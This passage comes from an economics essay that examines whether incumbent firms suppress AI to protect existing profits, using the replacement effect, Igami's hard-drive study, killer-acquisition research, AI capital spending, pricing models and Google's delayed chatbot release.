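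In Reinganum's race, a firm's chance of success this month depends only on what it spends this month. Gilbert describes other models in which past research counts. In some of them the leader gets so far ahead that its rivals give up, and in others the leader eases off and relies on what it has already learned while a follower spends heavily to catch up. AI development probably lies between the auction and the lottery. More computing power has improved models fairly predictably, which favours firms that can pay for it, but nobody knows when the next important idea will come.

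### Listening to the wrong customers

People often use the "innovator's dilemma", from Clayton Christensen's 1997 book of that name, to explain why incumbents are slow. His explanation differs from Arrow's, though both predict that newcomers will overtake established firms. Harvard Business Review's *The Other Disruption* (2016) gives the usual version. A newcomer sells a product that is worse by the ordinary measures and appeals only to a small group of buyers. The incumbent's customers reject it at first, but it improves quickly and they change their minds. By then the newcomer is a serious threat.

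Christensen's managers listen to their best customers, as business schools teach, but misjudge what those customers will want in a few years. Arrow's monopolist judges the new product correctly and still finds that it would add too little to the firm's existing profit. The same article describes another way to fail, in which customers want the new product but the incumbent cannot easily make it because the innovation changes how the parts fit together.

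The explanations call for different remedies. A company that has misread its market needs better information, while one protecting its profit already has the information and needs a rival, or a separate division free to compete with the old one. Premise 2 concerns only companies protecting their profit, so an incumbent that ignored chatbots in 2021 because its customers were not asking for them would not be evidence for it.

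### Evidence from hard disk drives

Christensen's best-known example came from makers of hard disk drives, which store a computer's files. The economist Mitsuru Igami studied the same industry in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017) to measure how much of the incumbents' delay came from fear of cannibalisation, where sales of the new product reduce sales of the old. Igami's 2013 working paper of the same title sets out the details.

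Desktop computers used drives with 5.25-inch disks in the 1980s and 3.5-inch disks in the 1990s. Firms that made only the larger drives had disappeared by the end of the century. Over five generations of drives, only about half of the established firms moved to the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers. Igami took his data from an annual trade publication that covered 178 manufacturers over 23 years, and focused on the change from 5.25 to 3.5 inches between 1981 and 1998.

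He could not learn from the records what managers feared, so he inferred it from a model. He used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, and from that calculated what each kind of firm would earn for any given number of competitors. He then estimated the one-off cost of adopting the new drive that best explained the firms' actual choices each year to stay as they were, adopt or leave the industry. Finally, he simulated the industry's history again without the fear of cannibalisation. To do this, he split each incumbent into two companies, one that sold the old drives and another that could launch the new ones without regard for the effect on the first.

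With the firms split in this way, about as many incumbents as newcomers made the new drives in the 1990s. The published study attributes at least 57 percent of the gap between incumbents and newcomers to cannibalisation, up from 51 percent in the working paper. Pre-emption shortened the incumbents' lag, which grew by as much as 59 percent when the working paper's simulation left pre-emption out. In the model, an incumbent's estimated chance of adopting in a given year rose to 37 percent around 1988, just before demand took off, and then dropped to 1 percent. By then about a dozen firms were making the new drives, and one more would have earned little from them.

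Igami also found that adopting the new drive cost incumbents less than it cost newcomers, so clumsiness alone cannot explain the incumbents' delay. The comparison slightly overstates the newcomers' disadvantage, since most of their cost was the price of entering the industry, and they could recover much of it by selling their businesses. Igami could not calculate margins of error for these costs. A bigger limitation for choosing between Arrow and Christensen is that firms in the model foresee demand correctly, whereas Christensen's explanation is that they did not. Any such mistakes must appear in the estimates as something else, such as a higher cost of adopting.

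The study is still the best evidence here that the replacement effect can outweigh a real threat of entry. Igami and Nathan Yang found that the same trade-off, between cannibalisation and pre-emption, helped determine where hamburger chains opened restaurants in Canada between 1970 and 2005. A new branch takes customers from the chain's existing branches, but it also occupies a site that a competitor might have used.

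### More than $700 billion in one year

If large technology companies were holding AI back to protect older products, we might expect them to spend cautiously on it. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a compilation of company figures, gives the four largest spenders' forecasts of their 2026 capital spending. Capital spending is money for long-lived assets. These companies now spend most of it on data centres and the computers inside them, largely for AI.

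| Firm | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $114 billion a year earlier. They spent about $250 billion in all of 2024. The money left over after this spending fell by 70 percent in a year, to about $62 billion for the twelve months to September, and in the third quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than they took in. Fitzgerald thinks the four will likely spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027.

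The chief executives have justified the spending with reasoning similar to the 70*p* in the example. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, partly because the company could find other uses for spare capacity. In a podcast interview in September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that he saw a higher risk in investing too little. Executives who are about to spend a great deal of shareholders' money have an obvious reason to say this, but they did then spend it, and some of what they bought will lose its value. About 65 percent of Alphabet's technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years.

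Much of this spending can be explained without pre-emption. Most of Amazon's is for its cloud business, which rents computers to other firms, and chief executive Andy Jassy told investors that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of Amazon's ordinary storage and computing. In this business AI adds to the old profit instead of replacing it. Microsoft's cloud revenue grew by 48 percent in a year, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same quarter. Amazon also rents computing power to Anthropic, which suggests that it isn't trying to keep Anthropic out of the market.

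Google's search engine fits premise 2 much better. Google added AI Mode, which answers questions with generated text, to compete with ChatGPT and similar services. It did so even though AI Mode queries bring in less money than the ordinary searches they replace. Its chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, acknowledged the lower revenue per query in October 2026. Alphabet's shares fell by about 12.6 percent on 29 October, after the results that prompted his remark. *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that search revenue was still growing, by 12 percent to $63.35 billion for the quarter.

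That release was not strictly pre-emption, because ChatGPT had already entered the market. The chance of entry was 1, and Google was choosing between 30 and about 45. Its earlier delay in releasing a chatbot, when the threat was less obvious, is a better test of whether the replacement effect held it back.

Capital spending is also weak evidence of whether a company will release the resulting models, because it may keep them for internal use. Internal use could be especially profitable for an incumbent. Gilbert finds modest support for the idea that cost-cutting processes are worth more to large businesses, because the saving applies to everything they produce. If AI cuts costs by 1 percent, a company with costs of $100 billion saves $1 billion, while one with costs of $100 million saves only $1 million.

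### When one technology could displace most industries

In all these models, a firm has one old product and one new one that competes with it. Karaaslan, in *Monopoly, diversification through adjacent technologies, and market structure*, notes that the theory has mostly dealt with a single market, and studies two markets that share a technology. Under certain conditions, the fear that a newcomer will enter a market first pushes established firms to diversify. Transformative AI might affect far more than two markets, including law, medicine, software, transport and most office work.

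On a simple view, the replacement effect should shrink as the number of markets grows. Suppose the new product in the example would also earn 400 in industries where the incumbent has never sold anything. Without a rival, the incumbent's gain from launching would rise from 20 to 420, and a newcomer's would rise from 60 to 460. The incumbent's incentive would therefore rise from a third of the newcomer's to more than nine-tenths of it. Alphabet's advertising profit is small compared with the total wages of desk workers, so Premise 2 is more plausible for an AI product that only improves on search than for transformative AI.

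That conclusion holds only if somebody can collect the 400. If several companies offer equally capable systems, competition may push prices down until most of the benefit goes to customers. An incumbent could then lose its old profit and gain little elsewhere, as premise 2 requires, but waiting would not prevent the loss unless all the other companies waited too.

Waiting may not preserve the old profit. Google earns its money from businesses that pay to reach customers, and if other companies' AI agents do the shopping, those businesses may have less reason to buy advertisements. The 100 that the incumbent expects to keep by doing nothing would then fall even if nobody launched a better search engine. Economists usually hold the rest of the economy fixed when they study one market, but that assumption is hard to defend for a technology on the scale of the industrial revolution.

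The executives' beliefs about what the firm would earn in second place may matter as much as any of this. If the incumbent thinks that a rival with transformative AI would take the whole market and leave it with nothing instead of 30, its gain from launching becomes 20 + 100*p*. The minimum chance of entry that justifies a launch cost of 40 then falls from 2/7 to 1/5. If it also thinks that the launch could cause a catastrophe, its calculation needs a term for that risk, which none of the models above includes.

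## How firms hold a technology back for profit

An incumbent that prefers to wait still has to keep its customers from getting the technology some other way, and premise 3 assumes that it can. The firm can suppress the technology, or it can sell it at a price few people will pay, which requires no secrecy.

Saunders and Levine (2004), in *Better, Faster, Cheaper*, searched American court cases, histories and journals for suppressed technologies. They found about forty documented instances and studied twenty closely. They wanted to predict which inventions firms would suppress and guessed that radical ones were most at risk, but firms had suppressed minor improvements too. The cases seemed to come from markets with few competitors, though they lacked the industry data to be sure. They did not check whether each invention was better than what was on sale, or whether someone else sold it later.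 Forty cases is few for an economy as large as America's, but the search could not count suppressed inventions that left no court or archival record.

American law does little to discourage firms from holding a technology back. In a 1908 case about paper bags, the Supreme Court held that a patent owner may use an invention or leave it unused, "without question of motive".

### Shelving an invention

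In 1930 Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, began funding work on magnetic recording. By 1934 its engineer Clarence Hickman had built an answering machine, and for six months callers to the laboratory could leave a message on it. AT&T then abandoned commercial development, and its customers waited another 17 years for the technology, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*.

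The historian Mark Clark found the reasons in AT&T's archives in the 1990s. Managers thought that people would use the telephone less if somebody might be recording them. *Bell Labs and Centralized Innovation*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that managers expected businessmen to worry that a recorded conversation could undo a written contract. They also expected to lose obscene or ethically dubious calls, which by one estimate in Clark's account made up about two-thirds of the total. A company that had tried to sell a competing recorder estimated that up to a third of the business was at risk. Saunders and Levine add that AT&T also wanted to keep other firms' devices off its lines and knew that moving into new markets would attract antitrust attention.

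This is close to what premise 3 describes, and the motive is documented in private memos, which are better evidence than an outsider's guess. The managers were also wrong, since people kept using telephones after recorders became common. But AT&T was never the only developer of magnetic recording. The Danish inventor Valdemar Poulsen had shown a magnetic answering machine in Paris in 1900, and during the Second World War the US government paid two other organisations to develop recorders for the military. AT&T could keep answering machines out of American homes mainly because it did not let customers connect other companies' equipment to its network.

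Kodak, the best-known example, developed and sold digital cameras, although the popular story is that it buried the invention to protect its film sales and went bankrupt as a result. Steven Sasson, a Kodak engineer, built a digital camera in 1975, and his managers were unenthusiastic. The camera took 23 seconds to record a 0.01-megapixel black-and-white picture on a cassette, and hardly anyone had a computer at home. Kodak patented the design, continued the research, sold digital cameras to professionals from 1991, and was a leading seller of consumer models in the United States by 2005. The replacement effect probably did slow Kodak down, because its digital cameras were never nearly as profitable as its film. But holding out longer would not have saved film from competition by Sony and Canon.

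A firm may also shelve a product because selling it would mean admitting a fault in what it already sells. In the 1960s, researchers at the cigarette maker Liggett & Myers believed they had found a way to remove cancer-causing substances from smoke, but the company never sold the resulting cigarette. Its assistant research director later gave two reasons: a safer cigarette would imply that the existing ones were dangerous, and someone at Philip Morris had threatened to "clobber" Liggett if it went ahead. To keep safer cigarettes off the market, the industry's largest companies all had to hold back. An AI developer might similarly hesitate to advertise a much safer model while millions of people were still using the old one.

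### Buying a competitor's project to close it

The best evidence on firms buying projects to shut them down comes from the drug industry, because databases track an experimental drug each year even after it changes owner. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects at over 4,000 companies across two and a half decades. A killer acquisition is one in which the buyer ends the project to remove a future competitor. Their example is Questcor, which had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug for infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor and then did not develop it.

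The economists could not observe motives, so they compared two groups of acquired drug projects. A project was "overlapping" if the buyer already had a drug, on sale or in development, that treated the same kind of disease by the same biological mechanism. In a given year, work continued on 13.4 percent of the overlapping projects and 17.5 percent of the others, after statistical adjustments. Before the purchases, the two groups had progressed at about the same rate. The gap was concentrated where the buyer faced few competitors and had years left on its own patent, the conditions in which a new drug would have cost it the most profit. Purchases of overlapping projects also clustered just below the size at which companies had to notify the US competition authorities.

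To estimate the number of killer acquisitions from this gap, the economists assumed that every overlapping deal was either a killer acquisition, after which work never continues, or an ordinary purchase, after which it continues 17.5 percent of the time. For the average to fall to 13.4 percent, 23.4 percent of overlapping deals must be killer acquisitions. Since overlapping deals made up 22.7 percent of all deals, killer acquisitions made up 5.3 percent of the total, or about 46 a year. If ordinary purchases instead progress as often as projects nobody bought (19.9 percent), killer acquisitions' share of all deals rises to 7.4 percent, or about 63 a year.

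This calculation assumes that killing explains the whole gap. *Killing Innovation?*, an article from the Yale Journal on Regulation, offers innocent explanations. A company might buy a similar drug as a backup and drop whichever one looked worse, or it might pool the data from both and discover a side effect they share. The economists had tested some alternatives. They found that the gap remained when the seller had only one drug, so buyers were not just picking the best of several. But that test doesn't rule out a choice between the seller's drug and the buyer's own. Buyers also paid no less for overlapping companies, which suggests that they weren't buying failing drugs at a discount. The estimate could also be too low, because a buyer with a similar drug may have skills that help it develop the new one, which would hide some of the killings.

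On the study's published figures, when a drug company bought a potential competitor to its own product, it meant to kill that competitor in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. The other 67 to 77 percent of these overlapping purchases had other motives. The article states that 92 to 95 percent of them seem to have other motives, but that is the study's share for all deals.

Software companies close a much larger share of what they buy, but not necessarily to suppress competition. Gautier and Lamesch (2021), in *Mergers in the digital economy*, found that the five largest American technology companies discontinued the product after more than 60 percent of the 175 acquisitions they made between 2015 and 2017. The data do not establish whether the buyers wanted the engineers or the technology, the product had failed, or the buyers were removing a threat.

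A later study, *Tech Giants and Startup Acquisitions* (Bottan and Gautier, 2025), began to separate them by tracing 327 companies that the same five firms bought between 2015 and 2021. Only 31 percent of the products survived, under their own name or inside a larger product. The researchers looked for deals in which the buyer already had a similar product and announced a closure soon after the purchase. Nine deals, under 3 percent of the total, fit if "soon" means the same calendar year or the next. Some of these closures may have had innocent reasons, but the count also leaves out 156 products that disappeared without an announcement.

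Estimates of killer acquisitions also depend on how the term is defined. *Google's Hidden Empire* (2025) notes that some economists mean buying a product to discontinue it, while others mean buying a competitor to remove competitive pressure. When Google bought Fitbit, a European consumer group asked regulators to consider whether the deal was a killer acquisition. Under the second definition, it could have been one even if Google kept selling Fitbit's watches.

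### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

Since 2024 large firms have often hired an AI start-up's leading people and licensed its technology, while the start-up itself stayed in business. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff of Inflection, maker of the chatbot Pi, and paid a reported $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models. That August Google rehired Noam Shazeer, who had left to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Google made a similar deal with the coding start-up Windsurf in July 2025 for a reported $2.4 billion, and Nvidia made one with the chip designer Groq that December for a reported $20 billion.

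None of these deals shut down a product. Pi and Character.AI stayed online, the start-ups could still license their technology to others, and within days another start-up, Cognition, had bought what remained of Windsurf. Britain's competition authority reviewed the Inflection deal as a merger and cleared it in September 2024 because it did not think Inflection had been a strong competitor. But Inflection turned to business customers, and Character.AI began to rely more on other developers' models. Each deal therefore weakened a company that had been trying to build its own leading models.

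In the drug study, Cunningham and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the inventors at acquired companies went to work for the buyer, and those who did filed fewer patents than before. In the AI deals, by contrast, the buyers wanted the people. Microsoft put Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI, and Google made Shazeer a technical leader of its Gemini models. A firm could also hire researchers mainly to keep them from its rivals. Economists call this talent hoarding, and it is the subject of *Startup Acquisitions* (2023). But a firm that was hoarding talent would be unlikely to put its new recruits in charge of its most important products. These deals are poor evidence of suppression because, although they reduced the number of independent competitors, they spread those competitors' knowledge to companies with many more users.

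### Refusing access

A firm can also obstruct a rival's product indirectly, by cutting off something the product needs. AI agents are easy to obstruct this way because they carry out tasks in other companies' software.

In May 2025 Salesforce, which owns the workplace messaging service Slack, changed Slack's terms to stop other companies from copying and storing customers' messages in bulk. AI search tools had relied on this copying. Salesforce cited data security, but it also sells AI tools that use the same messages.

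In October 2025 Meta announced that general-purpose chatbots could no longer use WhatsApp's connection for businesses. The rule took effect on 15 January 2026. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot left the app, while Meta's own assistant stayed. Meta said that chatbots were straining a system it had built for customer service. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule while it investigated, and the European Commission also opened a case.

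Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser whose agent can shop for its user. Amazon complained that the agent passed itself off as an ordinary shopper and put customers' accounts at risk. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted people to keep seeing its advertisements. In March 2026 a federal judge sided with Amazon in a preliminary order, which an appeals court then paused.

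Challengers also hold technology back. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI.

Each company had a reason besides profit, and some of the reasons may be good, since an agent with access to a customer's account can do damage there. But Salesforce, Meta and Amazon were all promoting their own AI products at the time, so they can't have wanted to stop the technology itself. Each made it harder for rivals to reach customers through a service it controlled, much as AT&T had done with its telephone lines, though people could still use ChatGPT directly in January 2026.

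### Charging more and selling less

A company can keep most people from using a technology without hiding or closing anything. If it has market power, meaning that it can raise its price without losing all its customers, it earns the most by selling less than it could. The Lerner rule gives the most profitable price *P*:

(*P* − *MC*) / *P* = 1 / *ε*

*MC* is marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. The elasticity *ε* measures how strongly buyers react to price. An elasticity of 3 means a 1 percent rise in price cuts sales by about 3 percent. In *Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) extend the rule to an AI company that also cares about society by replacing the 1 on the right with *M*. For a company that cares only about profit, *M* is 1. Concern for the total benefit to the economy pushes *M* toward 0, where price equals marginal cost. Concern for workers who would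 lose wages raises *M*, possibly above 1.

Suppose an hour of an AI system's work costs $10 to supply and the elasticity is 3. The profit-maximising price is $15. If the company sells 1,000 hours at that price, it makes a $5,000 profit. With *M* at one half, the price is $12, sales rise to about 1,950 hours and profit falls to about $3,900. At a price equal to cost, the company would sell about 3,375 hours and make no profit. Although it advertises the product to everyone, the profit-maximising company sells about 70 percent fewer hours than customers would buy at cost.

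An incumbent has reason to charge even more. If each hour it sells also costs it $4 of profit on an older product, it should treat its cost per hour as $14 instead of $10, which raises its best price to $21. It then sells about 364 hours, little more than a third of what a challenger with the same system and no older product would sell. Here the replacement effect raises the price but doesn't prevent the launch, so a search for suppressed technologies would miss it.

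For each of 525 American occupations, Lehr and Restrepo calculated prices for a hypothetical AI that could do the work at half the cost of a worker. At launch, the profit-maximiser charges about 32 percent above cost, because the workers still compete with it. As they move to other jobs, its markup rises to 50 percent. A company with *M* at one half starts with a markup of about 15 percent and ends at 20. A company that balances profit only against disruption to jobs starts with a higher markup than the profit-maximiser, especially for AI that replaces low-paid workers, so a high price can also come from concern for workers.

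The two economists conclude that an AI company with a lot of market power would do most good by not exploiting it, except perhaps in the very short run. Restrepo sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, though advice to charge less is unlikely to benefit an AI company. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, so the conclusion applies only to AI that poses none. The model also assumes a single supplier. If several suppliers sold similar systems, each would have less room to raise its price, so the incumbent in the example could not charge $21 for long if a rival offered the same work for $15.

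### Keeping the best model inside

A developer can also keep its strongest model for its own use and sell a weaker one. One reason is a shortage of computers. In August 2025 Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had better models it could not offer because it lacked the capacity to run them. If an hour of computing earns $5 from customers but is worth $8 when used for the company's own research, a profit-maximizing company will use it for research. The research value of that hour should rise as models get better at writing software and running experiments.

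A firm can also use a strong model to train others. In April 2025 Meta described a very large model called Behemoth, which it had used to train two smaller Llama 4 models. It released the smaller models but did not release Behemoth.

The third reason is copying. A competitor can train its own model on the answers of a released one, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Outsiders cannot question a model they have no access to, so the longer a developer waits, the longer its lead may last. (When Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected users in 2026, it gave security reasons, but the limit would also have saved capacity and made copying harder.)

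These motives are commercial, but none involves an older product. They apply to OpenAI and Anthropic at least as strongly as to Google or Microsoft, so an unreleased model is not by itself evidence that incumbents hold back more than challengers. If internal use speeds up the company's research, the effect is the opposite of what premise 3 predicts.

### How long a firm could suppress AI

To suppress a technology for years, a firm needs to be one of very few that have it. It also needs to keep the method secret, and the people who know the method have to stay or keep quiet. Bell Labs met the last two conditions well enough that Hickman's answering machine remained almost unknown until Clark found his notebook some sixty years later.

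AI developers are poorly placed to hold a technology back for profit. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid the full reasoning from users partly to protect its competitive advantage. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anybody with enough computing power could run a copy. A rival that bought DeepSeek to shut R1 down could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

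Researchers can also change employers easily. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Shazeer left Google and started a rival before Google paid to get him back. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A researcher whose employer shelves a promising idea for commercial reasons could easily find another company willing to fund it.

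AI comes closest to meeting the condition that there be few firms. Only a few companies can afford the computers to train a leading model, and one that is six months ahead can hold its model back for about that long before another company offers something similar. Saunders and Levine think suppression is less likely when several firms are racing, and in the drug study the gap between overlapping and other projects was concentrated in markets with little competition. If the number of leading developers fell to one or two, or if they agreed to wait, as the cigarette makers did, holding back for longer would become practical. At present, an incumbent has more power over who can reach its customers than over whether the technology exists. Meta, for example, can remove ChatGPT from WhatsApp but cannot stop people from using it elsewhere on their phones.

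## Google and the chatbot, from 2017 to 2026

People who think that incumbents hold AI back for profit usually cite Google. Its researchers invented the design behind modern chatbots, and it had a working chatbot nearly three years before ChatGPT came out. But it also had a very profitable search engine, and a chatbot's answers could displace the advertisements that paid for it. A start-up reached the public first. Google is therefore the case where premises 2 to 4 are most likely to hold.

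### Chatbots that stayed inside Google

In June 2017 eight researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which described the transformer, a design for language models that relates each word in a passage to the others and trains quickly on many chips at once. Google patented the design but has not used the patent to stop others from using it, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. A company trying to suppress the technology would hardly have published the paper. From October 2019 Google also used a transformer called BERT to help its search engine interpret queries, which improved search without competing with it.

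In January 2020 Google described Meena, a chatbot that could talk about almost anything. The company did not offer a public demonstration, and said it was still weighing the risks and benefits. Two of Meena's builders, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to share it with outside researchers and add it to Google's voice assistant. According to a Wall Street Journal account of March 2023, executives repeatedly refused, at least once because Meena fell short of the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two men left in 2021 and founded Character.AI.

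Google showed Meena's successor, LaMDA, at its developer conference in May 2021, again without releasing it. In August 2022 it began a very restricted release, letting some Americans try LaMDA through an app that allowed only a few set tasks.

### ChatGPT and the hurried reply

OpenAI released ChatGPT for free on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that it was a mistake to rely on the chatbot for anything important. About two weeks later, Google employees asked at a staff meeting whether their company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, answered that wrong information carried much more "reputational risk" for Google, so it was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer*.

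The caution did not last long. On 21 December the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Sundar Pichai later said he had not issued one himself, though others might have used the phrase. In January the newspaper described an internal presentation with plans for more than 20 new AI products that year. Google would create a "green lane" to speed up ethical reviews and "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take when releasing AI.

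Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, one day before Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine. An advertisement for Bard showed it crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. When reporters pointed this out on 8 February, Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8 percent, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. Mollman (2023) reported in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* that by early March the head of Bard was telling employees it was "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search". Google opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain on 21 March, through a waiting list.

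That April Google merged its two main AI laboratories. In December it launched the first of its Gemini models, and it later renamed Bard Gemini too. In May 2024 it began showing AI Overviews, short generated answers above the ordinary search results, to everyone in the United States. Within days users had found one that recommended putting glue on pizza. Google kept the feature but showed it for fewer searches. According to Rijo's *Is AI Mode doomed?* (2026), AI Mode became available to all American users in May 2025.

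Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and had reached Gemini 4 by the autumn of 2026. It had been late with a chatbot, but the Gemini app had a billion users by then, Huamani (2026) reports in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*. She also quotes the investment manager David Wagner, who recalled that people had seen Alphabet as behind in AI "not long ago".

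### Why Google waited

Premise 3 requires that Google held back because it feared for its search advertising. A page of results has room for several paid links, and someone who gets a complete answer has less reason to click on any of them. The New York Times quoted a former Google manager, Amr Awadallah, making this argument in its "code red" article. Emails from 2019, made public in the government's competition case against Google, show that its head of search at the time worried about the advertising side having too much influence over his product. These are signs of a motive, but nobody has published a Google memo that gives advertising as the reason for withholding Meena or LaMDA, whereas managers at AT&T wrote their reasons down.

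Chatbots were also expensive to run. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Morgan Stanley estimated that if AI answered half of Google's queries in about 50 words each, Google's costs could rise by $6 billion a year, a tenth of Alphabet's 2022 profit. That is a good reason not to put a chatbot on every search page, but it does little to justify refusing a small public trial. Google later said it had cut the cost of an AI answer in search by more than 90 percent in 18 months.

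There is better evidence that Google held back its chatbot for fear of false answers and embarrassment. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* describes executives' worry at the time that LaMDA would give answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. Executives had an interest in giving this reason, but people who had left Google said something similar. Shazeer, for example, complained that large companies faced too much "brand risk" to launch anything fun.

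Google also withheld AI that posed no obvious threat to its advertising. In May 2022 it announced Imagen, which makes pictures from written descriptions, but declined to release it or offer a public demo, citing possible misuse and biases in its training data. A generated picture could replace few Google searches. If advertising were the whole reason for Google's caution, it should have been much more willing to give the public access to Imagen than to LaMDA.

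Reputation is partly a matter of profit, though. According to Gizmodo, executives told the staff meeting that a chatbot's mistakes could damage trust in Google's other products. Much of that trust earns money through advertising. A start-up had no such products. This is a version of premise 4 in which the challenger risks less because it has less of a reputation to lose, whether or not its new product displaces an old one. The replacement effect, by contrast, would discourage an incumbent from releasing even a chatbot that never made a mistake.

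Ethical objections among staff explain less of Google's decision to withhold Meena. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later it fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell. Given these departures, Google probably did not withhold Meena to satisfy such critics. Its formal reviews may still have mattered, since executives cited the company's standards when they refused to share Meena. But in March 2023, according to the New York Times, two reviewers tried to stop the release of Bard because its answers were inaccurate and dangerous, and Google released it anyway.

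Some of the delay was plain slowness. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said in December 2025 that the company had invested too little after the transformer paper and had been too scared to release chatbots because they "say dumb things". Pichai said in autumn 2025 that Google's chatbot still had too many problems in late 2022, and that the company would probably have launched it a few months later anyway. Both men were looking back on an embarrassing episode, and Pichai's version is more flattering to Google.

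### Delay without a threat, speed under one

Google's sudden change of pace is the strongest evidence in the case. The new development between November 2022 and March 2023 was that millions of people were using another company's chatbot. The cost of an answer did not fall by anywhere near nine-tenths in that time, and the advertisement for Bard showed that false answers were still a problem. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google in May 2023, told the New York Times that the company had been a "proper steward" of the technology until Microsoft challenged its search business and drew it into a race.

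Before then, Google had little to lose by delaying the release of a chatbot. Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the competition case, found that Google had concluded from a 2020 study that it would not lose search revenue if it made its search results significantly worse.

However, we cannot tell from the timing which fear had held Google back. Suppose that releasing a chatbot in 2021 would have cost Google $2 billion in advertising, $3 billion in computing and $5 billion in lost trust, with no short-run benefit, so Google waits. ChatGPT then makes waiting more expensive, because users may leave for good, and Google releases its chatbot once that loss exceeds $10 billion. It would do the same if the $10 billion consisted of $7 billion in advertising, $3 billion in computing and no lost trust.

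ChatGPT may also have reduced these costs. Waiting no longer protects advertising income that would go to a rival anyway, and people who have seen one chatbot make mistakes may forgive another. Both the advertising and reputation explanations therefore predict a hurried release, so Google's hurry is not evidence for one over the other. Imagen supports the reputation explanation, but a single product is thin evidence.

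Premise 3 is true of Google to a limited extent. The company waited about three years after describing Meena to release a chatbot, perhaps partly for profit, but it published the underlying research and kept developing the models. Under pressure from a smaller firm, Google then loosened its safety reviews and gave up the cautious pace it had been setting. This helps supply the missing step before premise 5.

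Premise 4 gets less support. OpenAI had less to lose and moved first, but ChatGPT was not transformative AI, and it is far from clear that releasing it was a bad gamble for society. Google is also only one company, and its founders' votes protect it from impatient shareholders. An incumbent without that protection might have moved sooner.

### Search revenue since ChatGPT

The profit that Google was supposedly protecting has grown since the company released its own AI. The table gives revenue from Google Search and smaller services such as Maps and Gmail, which Alphabet reports as one figure. The 2024 and 2025 amounts are from Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K*, and the 2021 to 2023 amounts are from earlier ones. The last row combines three quarterly results.

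| Period | Search and other revenue | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $149.0 billion | +43% |
| 2022 | $162.5 billion | +9% |
| 2023 | $175.0 billion | +8% |
| 2024 | $198.1 billion | +13% |
| 2025 | $224.5 billion | +13% |
| January to September 2026 | About $187 billion | About +16% |

Operating profit also rose in the division that contains search, YouTube and Google's consumer products, from $121.3 billion in 2024 to $139.4 billion in 2025. If AI answers had cost Google more than they brought in, as premise 2 requires, these figures should be worse. But they don't settle the matter, because nobody knows what Google would have earned without chatbots, and a fear can influence managers even if it turns out to be wrong.

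The most recent quarter gives the fear some support. Growth in search revenue fell from 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 (Pichai, *Q1 2026 earnings call*, 2026) to 12 percent in the third. Queries meanwhile grew at their fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google's Philipp Schindler blamed the slowdown partly on AI Mode's lower revenue per query.

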